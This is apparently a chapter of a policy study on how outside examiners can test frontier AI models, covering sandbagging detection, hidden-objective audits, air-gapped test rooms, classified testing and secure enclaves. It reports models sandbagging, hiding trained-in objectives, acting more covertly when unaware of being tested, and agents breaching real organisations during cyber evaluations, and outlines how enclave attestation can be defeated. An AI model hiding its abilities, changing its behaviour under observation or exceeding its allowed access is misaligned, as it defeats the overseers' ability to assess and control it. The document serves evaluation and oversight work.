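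In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general sign of sandbagging. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information between positions in a text. The researchers measured which heads varied together while four models answered 400 exam questions, once honestly and once while sandbagging. They used four methods to sort the heads into groups, and in all 16 combinations of model and method, the connections within groups were sparser during sandbagging.

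The differences were small, from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, and rewording the honest prompt changed the measure by up to 0.24. But Niyigaba and colleagues found that switching off the heads that had lost the most connections restored more of the suppressed ability than switching off random heads did on average. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points.

Both methods require the experimenter to know when the model is being honest. An examiner facing an unfamiliar model doesn't know this, and if the "honest" recordings also contain sandbagging, the comparison may show nothing. If the model sandbags broadly, the examiner may be able to use harmless questions instead, provided there are some that the model can be trusted to answer honestly. Le and colleagues found that a direction learned from school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge when the model had learned to hide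 both in the same way. This approach probably wouldn't work on a model like Oak, which hid only one skill.

### Hidden aims are a different search

An examiner may also want to know whether a model pursues an objective that it doesn't admit to. In March 2025 Anthropic had four teams with different access look for a hidden objective planted in one of its models. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. This shows that people can find a planted objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and nobody can repeat the exercise with teams that already know the answer.

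Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, therefore used an AI agent as the examiner. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as successful if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

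With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. It did best, at 58.0 per cent, with a black-box tool that used another model to write many different text fragments for the suspect model to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the most resistant models. Steering the activations towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then followed up.

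This result is weaker evidence against deeper access than it seems, because the agent was looking for something that the models did whenever the right situation arose, so more prompts gave it more chances to see it. A sandbagger withholds its ability in exactly the situations that an examiner creates, so more prompts of the same kind may not help. The result also depends on the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often failed to make good use of the evidence its tools found. Skilled people might do better with the same tools, but an examiner can't assume that access to internals will help without practice in using it.

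### Apollo's case for white-box access

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, a policy post Apollo Research published in May 2026, bases its case on evaluation awareness. It cites an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of a version of o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned a test, so an ordinary test would have understated the problem.

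Apollo also cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model, which found written signs of evaluation awareness in 0.8 per cent of cases and signs visible only in the internals in 6.5 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with evaluation awareness in two models, some forms of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo therefore concludes that outside examiners need access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. They should also be able to use any method the host has for making its model less aware of tests. More generally, Apollo wants examiners to have functionally equivalent access to whatever the host's own evaluators used, unless the host can show that this is unnecessary.

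The demand for parity is the hardest to refuse, because a host that studied a model's internals before deciding to release it evidently thought they were informative and has already built the tools. Apollo is less persuasive when it says that examiners must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Its figures show that awareness can change behaviour, but not that it always does, and AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra found a good deal of misbehaviour using only an interface. The o3 experiment also required only edits to the written reasoning, which a host could allow without showing anyone the activations.

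False alarms weaken the case further, because the 6.5 per cent figure depends on tools that interpret internals, and these can mislead. After their game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. On the capability tests, the strongest feature in an unaltered Llama model had a label about refusing unethical requests, though the model was not refusing anything. An examiner who saw this in a suspect model might well have taken it as evidence of sandbagging. A signal from the internals is therefore a good reason to run more tests, but on its own it is poor grounds for an accusation.

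### Fine-tuning while the host keeps the weights

A host can let examiners fine-tune a model through an interface without giving them the weights. The examiner uploads training examples, the host's machines train a copy of the model, and the examiner gets a key to the new version. The blue team's one-example method would work here if the examiner could choose how many times to repeat the training and could also test the versions saved along the way.

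The host receives the examiner's training examples as well as the questions, which is worse than losing the questions alone because the examples contain correct answers. The examiner also can't observe the training. As a partial check, the examiner could include a made-up fact among the examples and ask the new version of the model about it. If the model gives the fact correctly, some training must have happened, though not necessarily with the settings the examiner asked for.

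The host may instead run the whole experiment itself. The examiner sends data and instructions, and receives scores and perhaps transcripts. This helps examiners who lack the computers or the staff, and lets the host use training methods it wouldn't show to outsiders. But it takes up the time of the host's specialists, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may not have enough of them to support deeper outside access.

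### The gpt-oss experiment

In OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss-120b, the host controlled even more, since OpenAI also chose the data. OpenAI planned to publish the weights, so it wanted to know what an attacker could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers played a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the model to stop refusing and then to get better at biology or hacking.

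The released model scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the overall gains in biology partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater skill, so the training exposed some existing abilities and added new ones. The tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

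The gains in hacking were within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. On OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, by one point on one biology test and trailed it on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk threshold, and this comparison contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full capability, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. An outside team could have tried to do better. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review the experiment rather than repeat it, because the necessary infrastructure and expertise are rare outside the major developers. This is a fair point about training on that scale, but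 it applies much less to the one-example method, for which the blue team mainly lacked time.

METR was one of the reviewers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI first gave it a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

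METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. METR asked for more checks on the laboratory-protocol test, whose earlier version had overestimated performance. In response, OpenAI reran the models on a corrected version and added training data aimed at the same skill.

METR had less success learning the threshold for classifying a model as "High". It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had thresholds for biology and chemistry, which it had registered internally in advance, but it did not disclose them. METR could therefore judge whether the experiment was well designed, but not how close the result came to the threshold. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published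 review. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, and says that its conclusions didn't change.

An examiner who relies on the host to do the fine-tuning has to trust that the host ran the training it described, used the model it plans to release, provided a fair sample of transcripts, and tried hard. A half-hearted attempt at fine-tuning gives a reassuring result, and from outside it looks much like a serious attempt on a model that has nothing to reveal. The examiner could test the host's procedure by supplying a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and asking the host to run the same procedure on it. If the procedure failed to recover the hidden ability, its failure to find anything in the real model would mean little. If it succeeded, the examiner would still not know whether the host had made the same effort on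 its own model.

The release of gpt-oss offered some protection, because anyone with enough money could download the weights and repeat the training. Outsiders can't do this when a host keeps its weights. A foreign examiner reviewing the host's fine-tuning would have to rely on the host's account of it, which a rival state is likely to accept only if it already had few doubts.

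## Testing in an isolated room on the host's premises

An examiner who doesn't want to rely on the host's account of an experiment can run it in person on the host's premises. The host loads the model onto a machine in a closed room with no outside connection, and the examiner works at that machine. The weights stay in the building, but the examiner can in principle personally fine-tune the model and study its internals.

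Brundage and colleagues point to a precedent in mergers, where the buyer has to study confidential records before the deal is done. The records go into a clean room, which is a separate physical or digital space. Only a clean team reads them, and its members stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an AI test, the clean team would be examiners who don't also advise a competing developer or work on their own government's models.

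The US government's strictest version is the SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room built and approved for handling classified intelligence. People who work there need a security clearance and leave their phones outside. A foreign examiner would normally lack the clearance, so the host would probably need a separate, similarly built room that holds no other secrets.

### From vetting to exit

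Hurel and colleagues list controls a host could place on outside access, including staff screening, session logs and "no-export environments". These controls and ordinary practice in secure rooms suggest roughly how a visit would go.

The host starts by vetting the examiners. It can learn a lot about its own citizens but much less about the staff of a foreign government, so it may reject some of them. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals can see. Each rejection could leave the examining team without a specialist. The two sides also agree in advance which tests will run, what may leave the room and what happens if a test finds something dangerous. Hurel and colleagues propose that examiners tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours.

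On arrival, the examiners hand over their phones, laptops, watches and anything else that can record or transmit. The host gives them machines it has prepared. The examiners' tests arrive on a drive, and the host checks the files for malicious code before loading them. If the check is thorough, the host can read the questions. The examiners could encrypt the questions and unlock them only inside the room, but then the host has to accept a file it can't inspect.

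The tests then run behind an air gap. The examiners send prompts, train copies of the model and record activations, while the host's staff stay nearby to fix faults. At the end, the host reads the examiners' notes and inspects any files they want to take, though it can't erase what they remember. It may release only a table of scores and a short summary. It then closes the accounts and wipes the working copies. The examiners will want it to wipe their questions too, but they can't confirm that it has.

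Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs as a protection against theft, but Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the host from observing or influencing the tests. A full log of what the examiners type would let the host observe the tests. One compromise is to log only how much data moves to each storage device, since copying the weights would show up as a far larger transfer than saving a few thousand questions.

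### White-box work, and the time it takes

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to read a model's internals as a high theft risk, because the examiner can read the weights. They rate permission to change the internals as the highest risk overall, because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. An isolated room should reduce both risks considerably, since the examiner has no network over which to send the weights and any changes affect a disposable copy that no customer will use.

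The examiner could therefore do everything the sandbagging experiments required, including training on a single worked example and editing activations. The main obstacle is time. Four people working 40 hours each during a one-week visit would have 160 person-hours. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game had 240 in total and could prepare its own tools, but still ran out of time. A visit that met Charnock and colleagues' standard for white-box access would last more than four weeks.

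Computing power can be as scarce as time. If the host switches the machine off every evening, a run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours on Zero Energy can't finish unless the examiner can save it and resume. If the machine stays on from Monday morning to Friday afternoon, about 104 hours, it can complete six such runs one after another. An examiner who wanted 300 runs would therefore need to do 50 at a time. For a large model, that could take up a sizeable share of a data centre, which the host would have to disconnect from its own network for the week.

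Examiners also lose time to unfamiliar software. Tools for studying a model's internals often depend on how that model is built, and the host may not want to reveal those details before the examiners arrive. The examiners may then spend the first days getting their own code to run, without being able to look anything up or download a missing component. Many tests also need a second model, as AISI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra did. The second model has to be inside the air-gapped room too, and a competitor's closed model almost certainly won't be.

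The host can remove some of these obstacles with little effort. It could install common open-source tools in advance, inspect the examiners' software weeks before the visit, and give them an openly available model with a similar structure to practise on at home. Brundage and colleagues add that the company under audit should provide enough computing power and technical support for the auditing tools. A visit without any of this help offers examiners much less than it seems to.

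The time and money each visit takes also limit how many there can be. Beers and Toner (2025) observe in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that outside studies are hard to scale because they typically require long legal agreements, a secure physical facility, limits on the questions asked, or some combination of these. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks could not easily host a month-long visit for each one.

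### Whose machine?

The most serious weakness of this arrangement is that the host normally supplies the machine, so everything the examiner sees comes through hardware and software the host controls. The host could load a weaker model than the one it uses, limit the computing power without telling the examiner, or display false activations.

Activations are hard for a host to fake because an examiner can change one and check whether the output changes accordingly. The fake activations would have to behave like those of a working network, and the easiest way to produce them is to run a different working network. White-box access therefore makes it difficult to lie about one part of a model, but it does little to stop the host from swapping the whole model. It also doesn't stop the host from training the real model to hide something before the examiners arrive.

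The examiner can test the machine by bringing the weights of a small open model, running the model in the room and comparing the activations with those the examiner recorded on its own premises. A mismatch would reveal a fault or a trick, but a match shows only that the machine handles that model properly. A dishonest host could treat its own model differently.

If the examiner brings the machine instead, the host risks losing the weights. It has to load them into the machine's memory to run the model, and a hidden storage chip could keep a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The host could insist that the machine never leave the building, but the examiner would then have to buy a new machine for every visit and leave the old one behind, along with any traces of its questions that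 remain inside. The host would also have to rule out a hidden transmitter.

Brundage and colleagues cite regulators who run their own test environments for food, medical devices and car emissions. Examiners can own the equipment when the product is hard to copy, as in these cases, but a model's weights are easy to copy.

When a company and an auditor are in the same country, the law may be enough to make either arrangement work. Rival states might instead put the machine under joint control, which is much harder than arranging a visit.

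### Testing in classified settings

The United States has tested commercial models in classified settings since 2024. That April, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, or attacking it to find its flaws. They wanted to know whether people could use the model to obtain dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic says that NNSA staff red-teamed its models for a year, then began developing safeguards with the company based on their findings.

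The classified setting protected the examiner's secrets as well as the host's, so weapons experts could use more of what they knew. An expert can't safely type a revealing question into a commercial interface, and even marking an answer right or wrong may disclose something secret. However, outsiders can't check a finding that rests on classified knowledge.

More companies have since agreed to such testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The announcement gives no figure for tests in classified rooms, so the agreements suggest that companies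 accept such tests but don't show that they are common.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order requires measures to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to guard against insiders misusing their access. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just above the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for the two lower levels of access.

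The public can learn very little about these tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its framework by early August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that by November the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that the center had stopped publishing its research.

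Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. This would be an improvement for American readers, who could trust that a second group had checked the work, but a foreign government would gain almost nothing because that group would also be American.

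A domestic classified test may delay a foreign one. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House asked both companies in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the United States early access. If a close ally has to wait, a rival state would probably get a later and shorter visit, if any.

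OpenAI placed a model's weights on a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. This gave the government the weights themselves, which a test visit is meant to keep from the examiner. Guards and an isolated network can protect the weights from outsiders, but not from the government that runs the laboratory. A company may accept this from its own government, which is also a customer and a protector. The case is a poor precedent for foreign examiners, because the host has much more reason to refuse them the same access.

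### Keeping the model in

Isolation protects the weights from the examiner and also protects the outside world from the model. The second protection matters because examiners often want a model with its safeguards off and with tools for attacking computers. The accident in AISI's 122 runs of July 2026 showed that it is dangerous to give such a model live internet access.

Developers had similar accidents in their own tests. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). That month, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

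An examiner can't rely on instructions or network settings alone to contain such a model, because either may contain a mistake that nobody notices until the model finds it. A true air gap is easier to check, because someone can trace the cables and remove the wireless hardware before the test begins. Inspecting files before they leave the room also helps, since they may include harmful code that the model wrote. Plain text and tables of scores are much safer to release than programs. With these precautions, a host may be more willing to provide a version without safeguards than it would over a network.

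However, the air gap makes some tests less realistic, because the model has either no internet or a simulated one. Astra noticed errors in AISI's simulation. Examiners studying how an agent behaves online have to accept this weakness, because the alternative is to experiment on people who haven't consented.

### When a visit is worth making

A visit is most useful to an examiner who arrives with a specific suspicion. If weeks of testing through an interface suggest that a model is underperforming on one kind of task, the examiner can test this by training a copy of the model on one worked solution. This takes little computing power and could fit into a few days. A visit is much less useful for a general search for dangerous abilities, since a team with a month of ordinary access and its own tools will probably draw out more than a team with deep access for a week.

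A successful test in the room is good evidence that the model on the machine has an ability, or that a little retraining defeats its safeguards. A failed test is stronger evidence to the contrary than it would be through an interface, provided the examiners had the time and tools to fine-tune the model properly. Even then, a foreign examiner has to take the host's word that this was the right model. The examiners will probably learn something about how the model is built, and they should assume that the host has read every question they brought.

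## Testing inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose contents the hardware hides even from the computer's owner. It is meant to protect the host's weights and, unlike an isolated room, the examiner's questions too. The host and the examiner each send their secrets into the enclave, the test runs there, and only the agreed results come out.

Chipmakers developed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't entirely trust it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such a company could cheat. The company could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. An examiner has the same two worries about a host that runs the test on its own machines.

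### Following one question and one weight file

Suppose an examiner has a secret question about a dangerous chemical and the host has the model's weights. Each party keeps its data encrypted on its own servers until the enclave is ready.

When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new encryption key, keeps it inside the chip and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave writes to memory. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it saves to disk. The processor destroys the memory key when the enclave stops. Someone who opened the machine and read its memory should find only encrypted data.

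During start-up, the computer also measures each layer of software it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test.

The chip then signs the list of fingerprints, producing a signed statement called the remote attestation. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The host and the examiner each supply a random number for the chip to include, which stops anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one. The statement also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this enclave can decrypt.

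Each party compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. Because a fingerprint doesn't show what the software does, the source code should be public and the build reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical copy with the same fingerprint. If all the fingerprints match, the examiner sends the enclave the key to the question file, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. The host does the same with the key to the weight file. If any fingerprint is wrong, neither sends its key.

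The enclave can now decrypt the weight file, load it into the protected memory of a graphics processor (GPU), decrypt the question and run the model on it. Neither party can look inside, because the approved software has no screen, keyboard or remote login. The program releases what the parties agreed on, such as the model's full answer or only a score. Then the enclave shuts down, and its copies of the question and the weights become unreadable.

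Testing inside a secure enclave is simplest when both parties can read all the code, but the host's inference code, which turns a question and a set of weights into an answer, may reveal how the model is built. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection. The examiner could then be fairly confident that the hidden code can't send the questions anywhere. But the list doesn't restrict what the code calculates, so a dishonest host could still use the hidden parts to make the model look weaker.

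Both parties also have to trust the chipmaker, because outsiders can't rebuild the firmware in Intel's or AMD's processors. Trask and colleagues point out that this firmware is the same for every customer, so the machine's operator can't alter it to target one examiner.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data its owners don't want to share, tried enclave testing in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. The participants used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of AISI's confidential ones. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of protection.

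Each organisation also prepared a mock version of its file, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher could write the test code and try it on the mock files, and both organisations reviewed the code before the enclave ran it on the real files.

Agreeing on and running a five-question test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the rest preparing and approving the test.

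The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but neither had a real secret to protect. OpenMined itself later wrote that the main goal was to do this with actual confidential assets, and that the pilot had not reached it. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would probably not allow for a commercial model. Large models also need many GPUs, and the timing of the traffic between them might reveal something about the model.

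### The Gemini evaluation of 2026

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it the first such test of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. This claim comes from the participants themselves and depends on those qualifiers. About three weeks earlier, Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, had reported that medical AI models could be tested on hospitals' patient data using the same kind of Google hardware, without exposing the data or the models' code. "Frontier class" is also a generous description of Flash-Lite, the lightest model in its family.

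One of the two examiners was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit where Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works. It used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. The other examiner, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, brought its own private prompts for eliciting content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how its software, PySyft, managed the exchange of code and files.

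Trask and colleagues divide the procedure into seven steps:

1. The host gathers its weights and inference code, the examiner gathers its questions and evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off, but gets no other privileges.
3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed fingerprints of its software.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each supplies a mock version for the other to work with.
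5. Each uploads its files and code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code, along with a signed confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved functions, and gives its consent.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to one or both parties, as they agreed.

The files enter the enclave before the parties have approved each other's code. This is safe as long as PySyft works as intended, because it runs nothing until both parties have given their approval. The parties have also already checked PySyft's fingerprint.

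The AVERI test used one machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. An examiner who sees the full answers can learn much more than one who sees only a score, such as whether a harmful answer contained anything useful.

*Double Blind Evals* shows that the procedure can run with a commercial model and secret questions. It gives no scores for either examiner's test, so it provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is. It is also the participants' account of their own work, since half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation and most of the others come from OpenMined and the examining organisations.

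The team reports three weaknesses. Rewriting Google's inference code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some code in the enclave was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds because doing so requires private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the overall setup.

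Google therefore owned the model and the data centre, supplied code that nobody else could check, and ran the service that confirmed which software was running. The uninspected code could, in principle, have copied the prompts. Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong, because it holds only if Google built and ran the system honestly.

The setup is much better at preventing accidents. If the host's ordinary servers never receive readable prompts, nobody can carelessly add those prompts to a training set. Such accidents seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of roughly half of the 31 models it examined. An enclave protects an examiner from such accidents considerably better than a contract or a promise not to log prompts.

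### Computing costs and model size

Enclaves on recent GPUs seem to add little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5 per cent, but they didn't measure it in their own test. They took the figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which sells the hardware.

An older type of enclave was far more expensive. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an openly available Meta model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The tests cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. Nitro Enclaves have no GPU, which explains most of the larger figure. The prototype also published its signed results in a public registry, so users could check whether the model they were using had passed the audit.

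Model size is a harder problem than running cost. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the terabyte of weights in a trillion-parameter model would fill 13 of them. The enclave would then have to span several machines and protect the connections between them. Trask and colleagues list this as future work, so their test doesn't show that the method is ready for the largest models, which are likely to interest governments most.

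The US government is also looking into these methods. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The two organisations plan to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. They intend the research to inform voluntary standards. The announcement shows official interest but reports no results.

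### How much elicitation fits inside

A common objection to enclave tests is that they allow little elicitation. An examiner who sees a model fail will usually want to reword the question, give the model another tool or try a different approach. The examiner can reword questions freely if the approved program accepts any list of questions, but a new tool or training method needs new code, which both parties have to review. If each review took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, 17 changes would fill an eight-hour day, and reviewing the code for a serious agent test would probably take much longer.

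The parties could reduce this burden by approving a more flexible program, such as one that lets the examiner send any prompt over an encrypted connection and read the reply. The examiner could then do nearly everything that ordinary testing through an interface allows, without the host seeing the prompts. But the host would lose the logs that help it prevent misuse. It could still cap the amount of text leaving the enclave, but it could not tell what the text was about.

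Examiners should also be able to fine-tune the model inside the enclave, which would especially help them find sandbagging models like Cedar. Their training examples, including any correct answers to dangerous questions, would stay secret, and the retrained weights would disappear when the enclave shut down. A program could also return activations, within limits set by the host. The Gemini evaluation, however, used only prompts and answers.

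Agent tests are harder because the model has to exchange commands with a simulated network. If the network runs outside the enclave, the commands leave the protected area and may reveal the test. If it runs inside, the enclave has to hold many more programs, and someone has to approve each one.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make dangerous tests safer, because a model that tampered with its test environment would change the software's fingerprint and halt the machine. This seems doubtful as a general safeguard because, by their description, the computer measures each layer as it loads, so a later change in memory might not alter the recorded fingerprint. The examiner would still need to contain the model by other means.

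### Secret questions can still be bad questions

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but the questions may still measure the wrong thing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that we can learn much from test results about other situations. For example, a model that refuses every hidden question about explosives may still help someone who spreads the request over a long conversation.

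Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. A host in a double-blind test can't point out that a question is ambiguous or that its official answer is wrong. Examiners can partly make up for this by having a trusted second institute review the questions, or by publishing questions they no longer need.

However, good questions are expensive to write, and they can stop being secret the first time someone uses them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the former CAISI, now called CAISSI. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale's head of policy says the company kept the questions away from models so that people could trust the results. Scale has since tested about 30 frontier models on them. If Scale tested the closed models through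 their ordinary interfaces, the developers of those models have now received all 600 questions. An enclave would let an examiner use such a set many times without revealing it to developers.

An enclave also doesn't stop a host from entering many versions of a model and publicising only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that one developer tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published only the top scorer. An examiner that tells the host the scores should therefore limit how many versions it tests or report every score.

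### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

The protection described so far depends on nobody being able to get secrets out of the chip or its memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) show that someone with physical access to the machine can do this cheaply. (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", another name for an enclave.) They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. An earlier study had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

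An observer using the device looks for repeated patterns in the encrypted memory instead of decrypting it directly. Such patterns appear because the processors that Chuang and colleagues studied always encrypt the same data in the same way at a given place in memory. The researchers used these patterns to recover the secret key that an Intel machine uses to prove it is genuine. Someone with this key can sign a false attestation for any software. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running programs with no protection, by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

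The researchers defeated Intel's enclave technology, which the Gemini evaluation used, and AMD's, which the 2024 pilot used. The attack became public in October 2025, only weeks after two others (The Hacker News, 2025).

Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as out of scope, because they expect whoever runs the data centre to guard the machines. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. The weakness came from a decision to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, which meant giving up stronger encryption. Large language models need that extra memory, so returning to the older design wouldn't help AI testing.

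The chipmakers' position is reasonable for most cloud customers, since a stranger can't easily get into a guarded data centre and open a server. It is much less reassuring to an examiner when the host owns the data centre, as Google did in the Gemini evaluation. After TEE.fail, two claims by Trask and colleagues look too strong. They write that a cloud company could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory, and that it would have to collude with the chipmaker to defeat the enclave. A host that had extracted a signing key could run software that copies every question, while the examiner still received an attestation with the correct fingerprints.

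A company would take a large risk for a better benchmark score, because several employees would have to commit fraud and keep it secret. An intelligence service that wants to know what a rival's weapons experts ask about would have very little to lose, and the information might be very valuable to it.

Moving the machine to the examiner's premises would put the weights at risk instead, since the examiner could carry out the same attack. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave users have begun to verify that the machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. Both remedies work only if the parties trust whoever runs the data centre. A host and an examiner who distrust each other would need a site that neither controls alone, and would have to inspect the machine together and guard it throughout the test. The enclave was supposed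 to make much of this physical security unnecessary.

### When to use an enclave

An enclave is most useful to an examiner who has a finished set of secret questions and wants to reuse them on later models. The scores are more credible than those from an ordinary interface because the host has had less chance to train on the questions. A clean result is weak evidence of safety, and attestation doesn't by itself show that the host uses the same model elsewhere.

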